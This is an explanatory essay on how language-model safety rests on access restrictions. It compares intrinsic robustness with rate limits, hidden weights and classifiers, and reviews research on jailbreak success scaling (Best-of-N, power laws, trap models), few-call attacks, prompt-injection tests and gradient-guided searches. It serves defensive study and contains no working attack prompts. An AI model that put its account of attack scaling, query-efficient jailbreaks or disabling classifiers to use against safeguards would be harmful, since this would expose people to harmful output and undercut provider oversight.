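# How Much Language Model Safety Depends on Restricting Attackers' Access

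## What is the difference between a robust model and a well-guarded one?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to text. Its behaviour comes from its weights, billions of numbers that the developer adjusts during training and leaves fixed while people use the model. Training on a vast amount of writing gives the model some knowledge that its developer would rather not share with everyone, so developers add safety training, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. The effects of safety training are stored in the weights, so a copy of the weights includes them, and someone who can alter the weights can alter them.

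Most people use a language model by sending requests over the internet to a provider, a company that runs the model on its own machines. The provider can place filters, request limits and identity checks between the user and the model. When an attacker fails to get harmful help from such a service, the model may have resisted or these safeguards may have stopped the attacker, and from outside the two look much the same. They are easier to tell apart with an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, run and change, because an attacker can run it without the provider's safeguards. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, for example, is downloaded over three million times a month from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026).

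### Attacks and how researchers count them

A jailbreak is an input that a user gives a model to get help that its developer trained or configured it to refuse. Some jailbreaks work for a single request, while a universal jailbreak works across many. In prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as a web page or an email. The agent, which may be able to send messages or edit files, then follows those instructions against its own user. The US standards institute NIST (2025) attributes this weakness to models receiving data and instructions through the same channel, so that a model can mistake an instruction planted in the data for a real one. NIST also applies the term "prompt injection" to some attacks by users. The narrower sense is useful because it separates jailbreaks from attacks in which the user is often the victim.

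The usual score is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests or attack scenarios on which an attack succeeds. It means little without the number of attempts allowed, so careful studies give ASR@N, the success rate when the attacker may make up to N attempts on each request. In tests covered by the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), sophisticated attackers given ten attempts got past safeguards about half the time (an ASR@10 of roughly 50%).

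A single attempt at some attacks requires a very large query budget, which is the number of calls an attacker can make to the target model. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that a well-known automated attack makes 512 queries at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 queries for one string of twenty tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A provider that cuts users off after a few thousand requests prevents them from running that attack against its service, but does not make the model itself any harder to break.

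Even when the number of tries is fixed, an attack success rate (ASR) depends on the model, the attacker's access, the sample of requests and the method of judging whether an answer was harmful. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue this in *SoK*, based on a review of 272 studies and their own tests. They also found that an ASR is sometimes low because the model cannot work out what a disguised request means. The attack then fails, and the model looks safer than it is.

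### What an attacker can see and change

Researchers sort attackers by what they can see. With black-box access, an attacker sends inputs and sees only the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, typically the probabilities the model assigned to each possible next token. With white-box access, an attacker sees the weights and can use them to compute gradients, which measure how a small change in the input or in a weight would shift the output. Usage varies a little. Nasr and colleagues call the middle case "black-box with logits" (logits are the raw scores behind the probabilities), and NIST's grey-box category includes attackers who know a model's architecture but not its weights.

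NIST lists the ability to change a model's weights, which it calls "model control", separately from the ability to see them. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has both abilities. Hiding the weights does not always prevent attackers from changing a model, because some providers of closed models sell fine-tuning, which is extra training on examples the customer supplies. This lets customers change a model without seeing its weights.

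### Where a protection sits

Safety training changes the model's own weights. Some other protections are software that the provider runs around the model. A system prompt is a set of instructions that the provider places before the user's input. A safety classifier is a separate model that screens inputs or outputs and blocks harmful ones. The remaining protections restrict or monitor attackers' access. Providers hide the weights and often the token probabilities, cap the number of queries, check identities and ban accounts. They also use account-level monitoring, which means looking for suspicious patterns across many requests, by account or in overall traffic.

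The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sorts protections another way. System safeguards stop people with access from eliciting harmful behaviour, access safeguards stop attackers from gaining access, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two working over time. This division suits a company that plans to keep hosting its model. But its definitions put safety training and classifiers in the same group, even though the two fare very differently once the weights are public.

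The table shows how three changes in the attacker's position affect each protection. "Design" means how the protection works, such as the wording of a system prompt, the method of safety training, or the rules a classifier applies. It excludes the model's weights, which have their own column.

| Protection | Where it sits | Survives unlimited queries? | Survives disclosure of the design? | Survives publication of the weights? |
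|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training | In the weights | Only as far as the model is robust | Only as far as the model is robust | Yes, until someone retrains the model |
| System prompt | Provider's software | Partly: persistent users may extract or override it | Partly: it still steers the model | No: whoever runs the model writes the prompt |
| Safety classifier | Provider's software | It can, if the classifier is robust | It can, on the same condition | No: the user can leave it out |
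| Hidden weights | Limit on what attackers see | Mostly: queries can reveal some details | Yes | No, by definition |
| Rate limits | Limit on how often attackers try | No, by definition | Yes: ten tries remain ten tries | No |
| Monitoring, bans and identity checks | Limit on who the attackers are | Partly: heavy use leaves more to notice | Partly: known criteria are easier to avoid | No |

Several entries marked "partly" or "mostly" are matters of degree. NIST cites work in which a small fixed set of queries recovered more than 60% of the system prompts for certain models and datasets. It also cites researchers who used only queries to work out the internal dimensions and one layer of commercial models whose weights were hidden. This leaked real information about the models, but far less than someone would need to copy them.

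The last column is much less ambiguous. A downloaded model runs on the attacker's own computer, where nobody counts the queries or knows the user's name. Casper and colleagues add that a developer can withdraw or patch a hosted model after discovering a problem, but can't reliably stop people using copies they have already downloaded. Everything in the table except safety training is an access-dependent protection, though classifiers fit that description less well than the others. Such protections last only while the provider controls what attackers can see, how often they can try or who gets access.

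### Secret keys and secret designs

Security engineers have an old rule for judging protections that rely on secrecy. In 1883 the Dutch linguist August Kerckhoffs published six requirements for military ciphers. The second was that the system must not require secrecy, so that the enemy could steal it without causing trouble. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern version, which is that a cipher's security must depend only on the choice of its keys, and everything else should be considered public knowledge. Claude Shannon put it more briefly as "the enemy knows the system".

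The principle allows a system to rely on a secret key but not on a secret design. A key is small, few people need to hold it, and its owner can replace it within minutes of a leak. Everyone who builds or maintains the system knows its design, and replacing that means building another system. Petitcolas concludes more generally that any secret is a point where a system can break, so a system should have few secrets and they should be easy to change. In a passage reproduced in Shostack + Friends Blog's *Friday Star Wars* (2005), the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder also argued that an open design lets outsiders examine a mechanism without weakening it and lets sceptical users check that it works.

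Nasr and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities, apply the same standard to defences for language models. They assume an attacker who knows the defence's design and has ample computing power, so that a test measures "the intrinsic strength of the defense rather than limitations of the attacker". Using attacks tailored to each defence, called adaptive attacks, they got past all twelve published defences they tried, most of them more than 90% of the time.

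A model's intrinsic robustness is how well the unmodified model resists an attacker who knows its design and can query it without limit. Unlimited queries matter as much as computing power, since even a large amount of computing power is of limited use against a hosted model that answers only fifty queries a day.

The standard still allows a defence to rely on an attack needing too much computation, as much of cryptography does. But Nasr and colleagues rule out calling a defence secure in that sense if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors could overcome it in 24 hours. Mathematicians can prove some ciphers secure under stated conditions, whereas NIST knows of no comparable proofs for widely used machine-learning algorithms. Any claim that a model is intrinsically robust therefore rests on the attacks people have tried so far.

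Real attackers don't have unlimited queries, so a standard that assumes they do seems a poor measure of everyday risk, because it rejects defences that work well in practice. A provider whose customers can make only a few attempts before losing their accounts is safer than its model's intrinsic robustness would suggest, and the people it protects have no reason to care which layer protects them. The stricter test is meant to show how much protection would remain if the limits failed or the provider chose to remove them.

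Hidden weights fit Kerckhoffs's principle awkwardly. They work like a key, in that much of the system's security depends on nobody else having them, but they have almost none of the properties that make a key safe to rely on. The weights of a leading model are an enormous file that the provider must load onto many machines to serve customers. Replacing them means training another model, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, put the cost of developing a closed model at hundreds of millions of dollars. They knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. A thief would have the same powers as someone who downloads an open-weight model, and probably a better model.

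Tamper resistance is the degree to which a model stays safe after an attacker changes its weights, for example by retraining it. Intrinsic robustness doesn't guarantee tamper resistance. A model could in principle withstand every prompt and still lose its refusals after brief fine-tuning on harmful examples. Conversely, if a developer has kept most of the dangerous material on a subject out of the training data, the model may be easy to talk into answering but have little useful to say, and an attacker who retrains it must supply the missing knowledge. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make tampering take a lot of both.

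### A four-digit PIN

A lock with a random four-digit PIN that shuts for good after ten wrong tries shows the difference between strength and guarding. There are 10,000 possible PINs, so a guesser who never repeats a guess gets in with probability 10/10,000, or 0.1%. Without the limit, the same guesser always gets in, after about 5,000 guesses on average and 10,000 at most. Even 10,000 guesses take less than three hours at one guess a second. The lock with the limit is useful, but its strength comes from the limit, since the PIN is the same in both cases.

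Real systems rely on limits like this one. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, part of the US government's rules for online identity, caps consecutive failed attempts on an account at 100. This gives someone guessing a six-digit code about one chance in 10,000. A lower cap would reduce that chance but lock out more legitimate users who had made mistakes. Language model providers face a similar trade-off when they limit queries.

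A language model is in some ways more vulnerable to repeated guessing than the lock. Someone who enters a wrong PIN learns only that it is wrong, but a model's refusal may give an attacker a hint about what to try next. Many different inputs may also work on the model, while the lock has a single PIN. And each bank customer has a separate PIN, whereas every account at an AI provider leads to the same model. Someone with a thousand accounts and ten tries on each gets 10,000 tries at that model, which would be enough to try every possible four-digit PIN. A limit per account therefore works only as well as the provider can stop one person from opening many accounts, so providers tend to combine rate limits with identity checks.

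Passwords show what happens when an attacker escapes the limit. A well-run website stores only a hash of each password, a scrambled version that is easy to compute from the password and very hard to reverse. An attacker at the login page has to submit guesses to the site, which counts them, but one who has stolen the hashes can hash guesses on their own computer and look for a match. NIST's *Strength of Passwords* puts the speed of such offline guessing at many billions of hashes per second, and concludes that a password must be orders of magnitude more complex to withstand it than to withstand guessing at the login page.

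Suppose the password is eight random lower-case letters, which allows about 209 billion possibilities. An attacker who gets 100 tries at the login page has around a one in two billion chance of guessing it. With the stolen file and ten billion guesses a second, the attacker can try every possibility in 21 seconds, so the password is safe only while the login page limits guesses. Fifteen random letters, the minimum length that NIST sets for a password used without any second check, would take about 5,300 years to exhaust at the same speed. This longer password is strong in Kerckhoffs's sense because the attacker can have the file, the method and a great deal of computing power, and still not get in.

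Publishing a model's weights puts everyone who downloads them in the position of a thief who has stolen a website's password file. Downloaders can try as many inputs as their hardware allows and use the model's gradients to choose each new input. They can also retrain the model, whereas a thief who alters a stolen copy of the password file doesn't change the website.

### Safety classifiers, the borderline case

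Safety classifiers are a borderline case. A rate limit only restricts access, but a classifier evaluates content, and in principle it could be accurate enough to withstand an attacker who knew exactly how it worked and could query it as often as they liked. Such a classifier would meet the standard that Nasr and colleagues set. Whether any existing classifier comes close is an empirical question, and NIST warns that these detectors can themselves be attacked and may fail on the same inputs as the models they monitor.

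A classifier only works if someone runs it, because it is a separate program and the model works without it. A developer can publish a classifier together with the weights. Casper and colleagues think this can be very valuable, but they also call it trivial for a user who has the model to switch the classifier off, so they leave output filters out of their list of safeguards that matter specifically for open-weight models. A good classifier may therefore need no limit on queries and no secrecy about its design, but it still needs the weights to stay with a provider that keeps it running.

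A classifier therefore makes the service more robust, but not the model itself. A company can fairly count the classifier when it reports on the safety of its hosted product. To decide whether to publish the weights, it would have to test the model without the classifier, because that is the version a determined attacker would use. If it published the classifier too, that would mostly help businesses that build on the model and want to screen their own users.

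## How fast does attack success grow with the number of attempts?

Providers usually let a language model pick its words with some randomness, so a model that refuses a harmful request once may answer it the next time. Suppose an attempt at one particular request succeeds with probability p, and that the attempts are independent of each other. All N of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so for that request

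ASR@N = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the example of p = 1%, where each attempt has a 1% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds rises to about 60% after 90 attempts and over 99% after 500, although the individual attempts get no better. A limit on attempts would be very effective against this attacker, who has less than a 10% chance of succeeding within ten tries.

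Success rates over a whole set of requests rise more slowly than this, because some requests are much harder to break than others. If half the requests in a test set have p = 10% and the other half have p = 0.1%, the average is about 5%. If every request had that average value, 100 attempts per request would break 99% of them. In the mixed set, 100 attempts per request break practically all of the easy half but less than 10% of the hard half, or 55% overall. After that, almost all new successes must come from the hard half, so the overall rate rises slowly.

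### Best-of-N and the power law

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) describe an attack that sends a model randomly altered versions of a request until one gets a harmful answer or the attempts run out. The attack, Best-of-N, needs only black-box access and doesn't use the results of earlier attempts to choose later ones. They tested it on 159 requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests for testing models. On Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, asking once without alterations succeeded for 0.6% of the requests, while Best-of-N succeeded for 41% within 100 attempts and 78% within 10,000. On OpenAI's GPT-4o, Best-of-N succeeded for 50% within 100 attempts, at a cost of nine dollars, and 89% within 10,000.

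The requests differed in difficulty. Hughes and colleagues ranked them by the number of attempts each took, and the rankings for most pairs of models agreed fairly well, with correlations of 0.6 to 0.8. Luck also mattered a good deal, since a successful text prompt worked only about 30% of the time when they sent it again at the same level of randomness.

They also found that −log(ASR), with ASR written as a fraction, shrank roughly in proportion to N^(−b), where N is the number of attempts and b is a constant. This is a power law, meaning that each tenfold increase in attempts shrinks −log(ASR) by the same factor. Using only the first 1,000 attempts on text requests, they could forecast the success rate at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. But they had no explanation for the value of b, which they found for each model by fitting a line to its results.

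*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives a power law from the spread of difficulty. It assumes that p varies across requests according to a Beta distribution, which can take many shapes between 0 and 1 depending on its two parameters, α and β. Its density is proportional to p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1). A small α means that many requests have a p close to zero, and a large β means that few have a high p.

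The share of requests still unbroken after N attempts is the average of (1 − p)^N over this distribution. Multiplying the density by (1 − p)^N just raises the exponent of (1 − p) by N, so the average is a ratio of two Beta functions, the constants that make such densities add up to one:

unbroken share = B(α, β + N) / B(α, β) = [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × [Γ(β + N) / Γ(α + β + N)]

Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to numbers that aren't whole. For large N the second bracket comes close to N^(−α), which leaves

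unbroken share ≈ C × N^(−α), where C = Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)

An informal argument shows why α is the exponent. After N attempts, the requests still unbroken are mostly those with p below about 1/N, because that many attempts would probably have broken any request with a higher p. Under a Beta distribution, the share of requests with p below a small x is proportional to x^α, so setting x to 1/N shows that the unbroken share shrinks roughly as N^(−α). In the long run, the growth of the curve therefore depends on how many requests have a very low p. This result fits the earlier finding, because −log(ASR) is almost equal to the unbroken share when ASR is close to 100%.

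To test the formula, Feng and colleagues ran three attacks on two models, scored each combination with two automated judges, and measured success rates of between 72% and 100% at 1,000 attempts. Using only 100 attempts per request, they predicted these rates with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. The average error was 12 points when they instead estimated p for each request from its own 100 attempts and used the simple formula at the start of this section. That method treats any request whose first 100 attempts all fail as unbreakable, but many such requests succeed in later attempts.

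### What a limit on attempts buys

Feng and colleagues set α = 0.4 and β = 4 in a simulation to check their fitting method. The table applies their formula to those values and compares the result with a set of requests that all have p equal to the average. The plain power law fails when N is small (at one attempt it gives an unbroken share of 169%), so the table uses their small-N correction, which replaces N with N + β + (α − 1)/2, or N + 3.7 here.

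| Attempts per request | Success when requests vary in difficulty | Success if every request had p = 9.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 41% | 61% |
| 100 | 74% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 89% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 96% | 100% |

Once N is large, halving the unbroken share takes 2^(1/0.4), or about 5.7, times as many attempts, and cutting it to a tenth takes over 300 times as many. This slow decline makes it hard for an attacker to get every last request answered, but it also limits how much a provider gains by restricting attempts. Reducing the number of allowed attempts by a factor of 5.7 only doubles the unbroken share.

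In this example, cutting the allowance from 1,000 attempts to 100 lowers the attacker's success rate from 89% to 74%, and cutting it to ten lowers the rate to 41%. The rate passes 50% at the eighteenth attempt. Going from 10,000 attempts to ten lowers it from 96% to 41%, whereas the same reduction for the four-digit PIN lowered the thief's chance from 100% to 0.1%. The limit helps much less here because a large part of the attacker's success comes in the first few attempts, which any usable service has to allow.

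Actual attacks may start from a higher point than this. Feng and colleagues found that β is often below 2 for common attacks, which at the same α would mean a first-attempt success rate of at least 17%. The later growth can also be slower. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Best-of-N reduced the unbroken share from 59% to 22% between 100 and 10,000 attempts, which is equivalent to an exponent of about 0.2. (Feng and colleagues say in one place that risk grows fastest when α is small. Their own formula gives the opposite, since a small α means more stubborn requests and therefore more attempts to get through them.)

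A limit on attempts protects well against the requests that are least likely to succeed. If each attempt has a 0.01% chance of success, an attacker has a 1% chance of succeeding within 100 attempts and a 63% chance within 10,000. A limit would therefore prevent more harm than the averages suggest if these requests were also the most dangerous. ASR doesn't measure whether they are, because it gives every request the same weight.

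### A disputed exponent

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) argues that there is no fixed power law. The paper borrows a "trap model" from the physics of glass, in which a system escapes from one state to another when random fluctuations carry it over a barrier. Each harmful request has its own barrier, and p falls exponentially as the barrier gets higher. Barrier heights roughly follow a bell curve across requests, so p has a log-normal distribution instead of a Beta distribution. A log-normal distribution has far fewer requests with p extremely close to zero, so the curve keeps getting steeper instead of settling to one exponent.

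Biroli measured this on small open-weight models, using up to 10,000 attempts on each of 400 requests. The exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts. Doubling the attempts breaks about 7% of the remaining requests when the exponent is 0.1, and 75% when it is 2.

Some of that rise is consistent with Feng and colleagues' account, because a Beta distribution also gives a low exponent at first. In the example with α = 0.4 and β = 4, the exponent is about 0.14 at two attempts, then climbs and levels off towards 0.4. Biroli saw no levelling off. When Biroli fitted the trap model and the Beta distribution to the first 100 attempts and extrapolated to 10,000, the trap model's estimates of the unbroken share were typically off by a factor of about 1.2. The Beta distribution's estimates were off by a factor of 1.7 for one language model and nearly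 2 for another.

In the trap-model paper, Biroli also disputes a claim of even faster growth. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) reports that success grows slowly, as a polynomial, under ordinary repeated sampling, but exponentially when the attacker adds a prompt injection. Biroli saw a switch to exponential growth too, but attributes it to the finite size of the test set. Once the hardest request in the set is practically the only one left, the failure rate falls in proportion to (1 − p)^N, where p is the chance that a single attempt at that request succeeds. The switch came later when Biroli used larger subsets of the requests, as this explanation predicts.

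I expect the steepening is real, at least for some models, since Hughes and colleagues had already noticed success on GPT-4o growing slightly faster than a power law. I am less sure how far it extends. The models Biroli tested had between three and nine billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models. Most of the experiments also added noise directly to the model's internal representation of the prompt, which requires white-box access, though a smaller test with altered text gave a similar pattern. The method also doesn't cover attacks that learn from earlier replies.

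The choice of formula matters little to a provider deciding how many attempts to allow. On one of the two models in the extrapolation test, the rival formulas were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts. The choice matters more for a downloaded model, where an attacker can make 10,000 or more attempts and the trap model implies that fewer requests will keep failing.

### Counting the judge's mistakes

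Most of these studies use another model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and its false positives accumulate over repeated attempts just as successful attacks do. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, then after 100 attempts at each request it will have counted about 63% of requests as successful attacks, even if the model never gave a harmful answer. Part of the measured rise in attack success can therefore come from the judge's errors.

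Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests, in their original wording, to Llama 2-7B, an older open-weight model from Meta. When they sent each request once, the success rate was zero under both of their scoring methods. When they sent each request 100 times, the rate was 100% under a simple check that counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase, and 50% under a language model that scored answers for being specific and convincing. Even the lower figure is a notable increase for requests that were only repeated. However, some of the answers were incoherent or unrelated to the request, and Nguyen and colleagues had not established the accuracy of the stricter judge either.

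Biroli had people check 500 answers from one of the models. Only 14% of the answers flagged by the main automated judge were actually harmful, compared with 79% for a second judge. The exponent rose under both judges, so the main judge's errors don't undermine the argument about the shape of the curve, but they do make its absolute success rates of little use. Hughes and colleagues reviewed every apparent success by hand, so their figures for Claude and GPT-4o are more trustworthy than most.

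### Attacks that need only a few attempts

Best-of-N wastes attempts because it ignores the model's replies. In other attacks, the attacker uses a second language model to write the prompts and, often, to revise them after refusals. Each attempt may then be more likely to succeed than the last, and the formulas above no longer apply because they assume independent attempts.

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 attacks whose published success rates came from very different numbers of attempts. It gave each attack the same budget of up to 100 calls to the target model per request. Every reply from the target counted as a call, including refusals and any practice runs, and each attack stopped at its first success. Calls to the attacker's own model were counted separately.

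The ranking of the attacks depended on how many attempts they were allowed. TAP, an attack that develops several lines of prompts at once and drops the unpromising ones, did better early on. On Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, it had succeeded on 60.5% of requests after five calls, compared with 43.5% for Best-of-N. After 100 calls, Best-of-N was ahead, by 96.0% to 91.5%. Feng and colleagues saw a similar reversal on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, where Best-of-N started behind a different attack but overtook it within 15 attempts. Comparing attacks at only one number of attempts can therefore identify the wrong one as the main threat. For a provider that strictly limits attempts, the relevant success rates are those after the first few.

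Some attacks needed very few calls. On the same Llama model, one fixed template succeeded on 62% of requests with a single call each. Across five models, the most successful attack succeeded on an average of 98.7% of requests within 100 calls and used only 3.9 calls per request. It did so by making many more calls to the attacker's own model to rewrite each prompt before sending it. A provider can't limit those calls because they run on someone else's computer.

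The five models included none of the newest ones, so He and colleagues also tested more recent systems, with 100 requests, at most 20 calls for each and a stricter judge. Here the attack that had averaged 98.7% managed only 31% on GPT-5. A new attack that combined parts of earlier ones did much better:

| Target model | Best-of-N, 20 calls | Combined attack, 20 calls |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7% | 85% |
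| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12% | 46% |

The combined attack averaged 7.2 calls per request on GPT-5, including failed requests, which used all 20 calls. It took about five calls for each success. An account limited to 20 calls a day could therefore get through nearly three requests a day. A strict query limit may do little to stop ordinary harmful requests like those in public test sets, even if the provider can enforce it.

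The limit still works against cruder attacks such as Best-of-N, which with 20 calls would have failed on 93% of the requests to GPT-5. The comparison may be slightly unfair to Best-of-N, because He and colleagues turned off the randomness in the target models' replies. In Hughes and colleagues' tests of text models, doing so lowered the attack's success rate by 0.7 to 27.7 percentage points, far too little to explain the gap between 7% and 85%. A query limit mostly filters out people who don't have a good attack, and it becomes less useful once someone publishes one.

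The 85% figure has limitations. The GPT-5 version tested dates from August 2025, and the attack failed against Claude Sonnet 4.6 on more than half of the requests. The count of calls also excludes the effort of designing the attack, as He and colleagues acknowledge. An attacker starting from nothing would need many more than 20 calls, to the target model or another, to develop an attack that works in five.

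### When the victims make the attempts

With prompt injection, an attacker's hidden instructions may be read by many other people's agents. Each reading is an attempt made on that agent's user's account, so a limit on the attacker's account does not restrict it. Anthropic notes in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (the safety report released with the model) that a single planted text could compromise any agent that processes it, without the attacker having to choose a target.

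The security company Gray Swan tested Opus 4.5 with attacks from a competition among thousands of expert testers, choosing ones that had worked on several models. The success rate was 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Success rates against some competing models were as high as 92%. Anthropic's system card confirms the test's design and charts results for hidden instructions alone and for a broader set that adds jailbreaks and direct attacks by the user. Success rates were higher on the broader set for every model. The Decoder describes its figures as prompt injection, but they appear to come from the broader set.

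If every scenario had been equally vulnerable, a first-attempt success rate of 4.7% would have risen to about 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The actual curve flattens much earlier, as the curves for jailbreaks do. The share of scenarios in which every attempt had failed fell from 66% after ten attempts to 37% after 100. If that pace continued, halving the remaining share would take about 15 times as many attempts, but three data points are too few to show whether it would continue.

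For an attacker who can reach many agents, the 4.7% success rate from a single attempt may matter more than the 63.0%. If 1,000 agents each read a planted page once, then at a 4.7% success rate the attacker would hijack about 47 of them. This is a rough estimate, because the 4.7% is an average over many attacks and scenarios, and a particular page might work on nearly all of the agents or none.

The attacks in that test were also fixed in advance, and Anthropic warns that determined attackers with time to work on a model's specific weaknesses would probably do better. Yet when Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 against an adaptive attacker, the success rates were lower. In coding tasks, with the model reasoning at length before acting and no additional safeguards, the attacker succeeded 0.3% of the time on the first attempt and 10.0% of the time with 200 attempts to refine its attack. For the slightly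 older Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rates were 17.7% and 70.0%.

In another test, where the model operated a computer, 200 attempts against Opus 4.5 produced no successes under the same conditions. That test seems to have been small, since its other success rates after 200 attempts are all multiples of one fourteenth. If there were 14 scenarios, a true success rate of nearly 20% would still produce no successes about one time in 20. The range from 0% to 63% for one model suggests that the type of task and the choice of attacks matter as much as the number of attempts.

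### Counting computation instead of queries

An attacker who has downloaded a model is limited mainly by the cost of computing, so some researchers measure an attack by the number of arithmetic operations it needs. This follows cryptography, where a cipher's "work factor" is the computation required to break it. Counting operations also accounts for the fact that attack steps can differ greatly in how much computation they require.

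*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) compared three attacks in this way, allowing each ten steps. One was a white-box attack that used gradients and ran the target model on 128 candidate prompts at every step. Another used a second language model to revise the prompt, and the simplest used ready-made templates. On the seven-billion-parameter version of the open-weight model Qwen2.5, the gradient attack needed about 400 trillion operations to succeed on half of the requests, while the revising attack needed 39 trillion and the templates 23 trillion, a difference that counting steps would mostly have hidden.

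The same measurements show that a model that takes more computation to attack isn't always more robust. With the gradient attack, breaking half of the requests took 20 times as much computation on the seven-billion-parameter model as on a version with half a billion parameters. But the larger model takes roughly 15 times as much computation to run, which accounts for most of the increase. With templates, the computation needed rose only by a factor of 2.8, and they still broke 94% of requests within ten steps, compared with 99% on the smaller model. An attacker will generally choose the method that needs less computation. Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, also found that attacks that rewrite prompts achieve more with the same amount of computation than attacks based on mathematical optimisation.

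The ranking of defences, like that of attacks, can change as the attacker puts in more effort. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared a small Qwen model with a version that had received extra safety training. Against the attack that revises its prompts, the ordinary version held up better when the attacker put in little effort, but the retrained version did better when the attacker put in more. A success rate measured at only one number of attempts would not have shown this reversal.

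He and colleagues object that outsiders usually can't calculate how much computation a closed model uses. They add that two attacks using equal amounts of computation may carry very different risks of detection, because the provider sees only the calls to its own model. An attacker can also make fewer of those calls by doing more computation on another model. Ehghaghi and colleagues developed prompts on a small open-weight model and then tried them on a larger one that they treated as closed. The prompts succeeded on 15% of requests, and more computation on the small model didn't raise the figure.

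Calls to the target are the better measure for a hosted model, where the provider can count and limit them, while computation is better once the weights are public. Attacks on small models need only modest computation. Ehghaghi and colleagues ran even the computationally intensive gradient attack on a single graphics card, where ten steps on each of 200 requests took between three and ten hours, or one to three minutes per request.

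## What does an attacker gain from seeing the weights, the system prompt or the defence?

Someone who downloads a model avoids the provider's limits on attempts and can also inspect the model's internal computations. Attackers of hosted models sometimes get some inside information too. A provider may show token probabilities, a company may publish a paper about its defence, and a user may persuade a chatbot to repeat its system prompt. Seeing this information gives an attacker less power than changing the model would, because the safety training stays in place and the attacker still has to find an input that gets past it.

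### How inside information guides a search

Suppose an attacker wants a model to open its reply with words of agreement instead of a refusal. Given a prompt, the model assigns that opening some probability p. The loss, −log p, is large when the opening is very unlikely and zero when it is certain, so it measures how far the prompt is from working. An attacker who can calculate the loss can see progress while the model is still refusing. If rewording the prompt raises p from one in a million to one in 10,000, the loss falls from 13.8 to 9.2 (using natural logarithms). Someone who sees only the replies gets a refusal both times, and would need around 10,000 tries with the better prompt to see the opening once.

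If the lock with the four-digit PIN gave partial feedback of this kind, showing how many digits of each guess were right, a thief could work out one digit at a time and would need at most 40 guesses instead of 10,000. Language models give a messier signal because the effect of one word depends on the words around it, but the search works on the same principle.

Token probabilities are enough to calculate the loss, but each candidate prompt requires a query. Gradients also indicate which changes are worth testing. The best-known attack that uses them is GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), published in 2023, the 256,000-query attack mentioned earlier. At each of its 500 steps, it uses gradients to shortlist replacements, calculates the loss for 512 candidates and keeps the best. With a string of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000, there are 640,000 ways to replace a single token. Testing 512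 of them at random would cover less than 0.1%, whereas one gradient calculation estimates the loss for all of them.

The estimates are rough because a gradient describes the effect of a very small change, and swapping one word for another is a large change. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient attacks on language models still unreliable, and generally recommend attacks that work directly on text. A low loss also guarantees only a promising start to the response, and the model may still go on to refuse or write something useless.

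An attacker who sees only the model's text replies can still learn a good deal from them, because a reply may explain a refusal or answer part of the request. In the search attack that Nasr and colleagues designed, a second language model scores the target's replies from 1 to 10. They found that these scores guided the search better than token probabilities, which they describe as not useful for it. They also considered scoring replies only as success or failure, but concluded that this would make the search little better than random guessing, since all failures would look alike. A provider that answers every blocked request with the same fixed message therefore withholds useful information from attackers, but legitimate users also don't learn what they did wrong.

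### White-box attacks are not always stronger

If inside information helps this much in principle, attacks that use the weights should succeed more often than attacks that don't. The review by Hong and colleagues allows a comparison, because they ran 20 attacks on 11 models using the same 100 harmful requests throughout. They ran the 16 black-box attacks on every model. The other four attacks need the weights, so they ran those only on the five open-weight models. The table gives success rates on these five models with no added defence. The first column of figures is for requests sent as written, with no attack.

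| Model | No attack | Average of 16 black-box attacks | Average of 4 white-box attacks | Best black-box attack | Best white-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 55.2% | 24.8% | 48.3% | 71.0% | 81.1% |
| Yi-1.5-6B | 52.0% | 46.4% | 47.0% | 85.0% | 96.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.0% | 39.4% | 55.0% | 90.0% | 98.0% |
| Phi-4-instruct | 18.0% | 29.5% | 30.4% | 80.0% | 81.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.0% | 44.0% | 30.7% | 97.0% | 78.0% |

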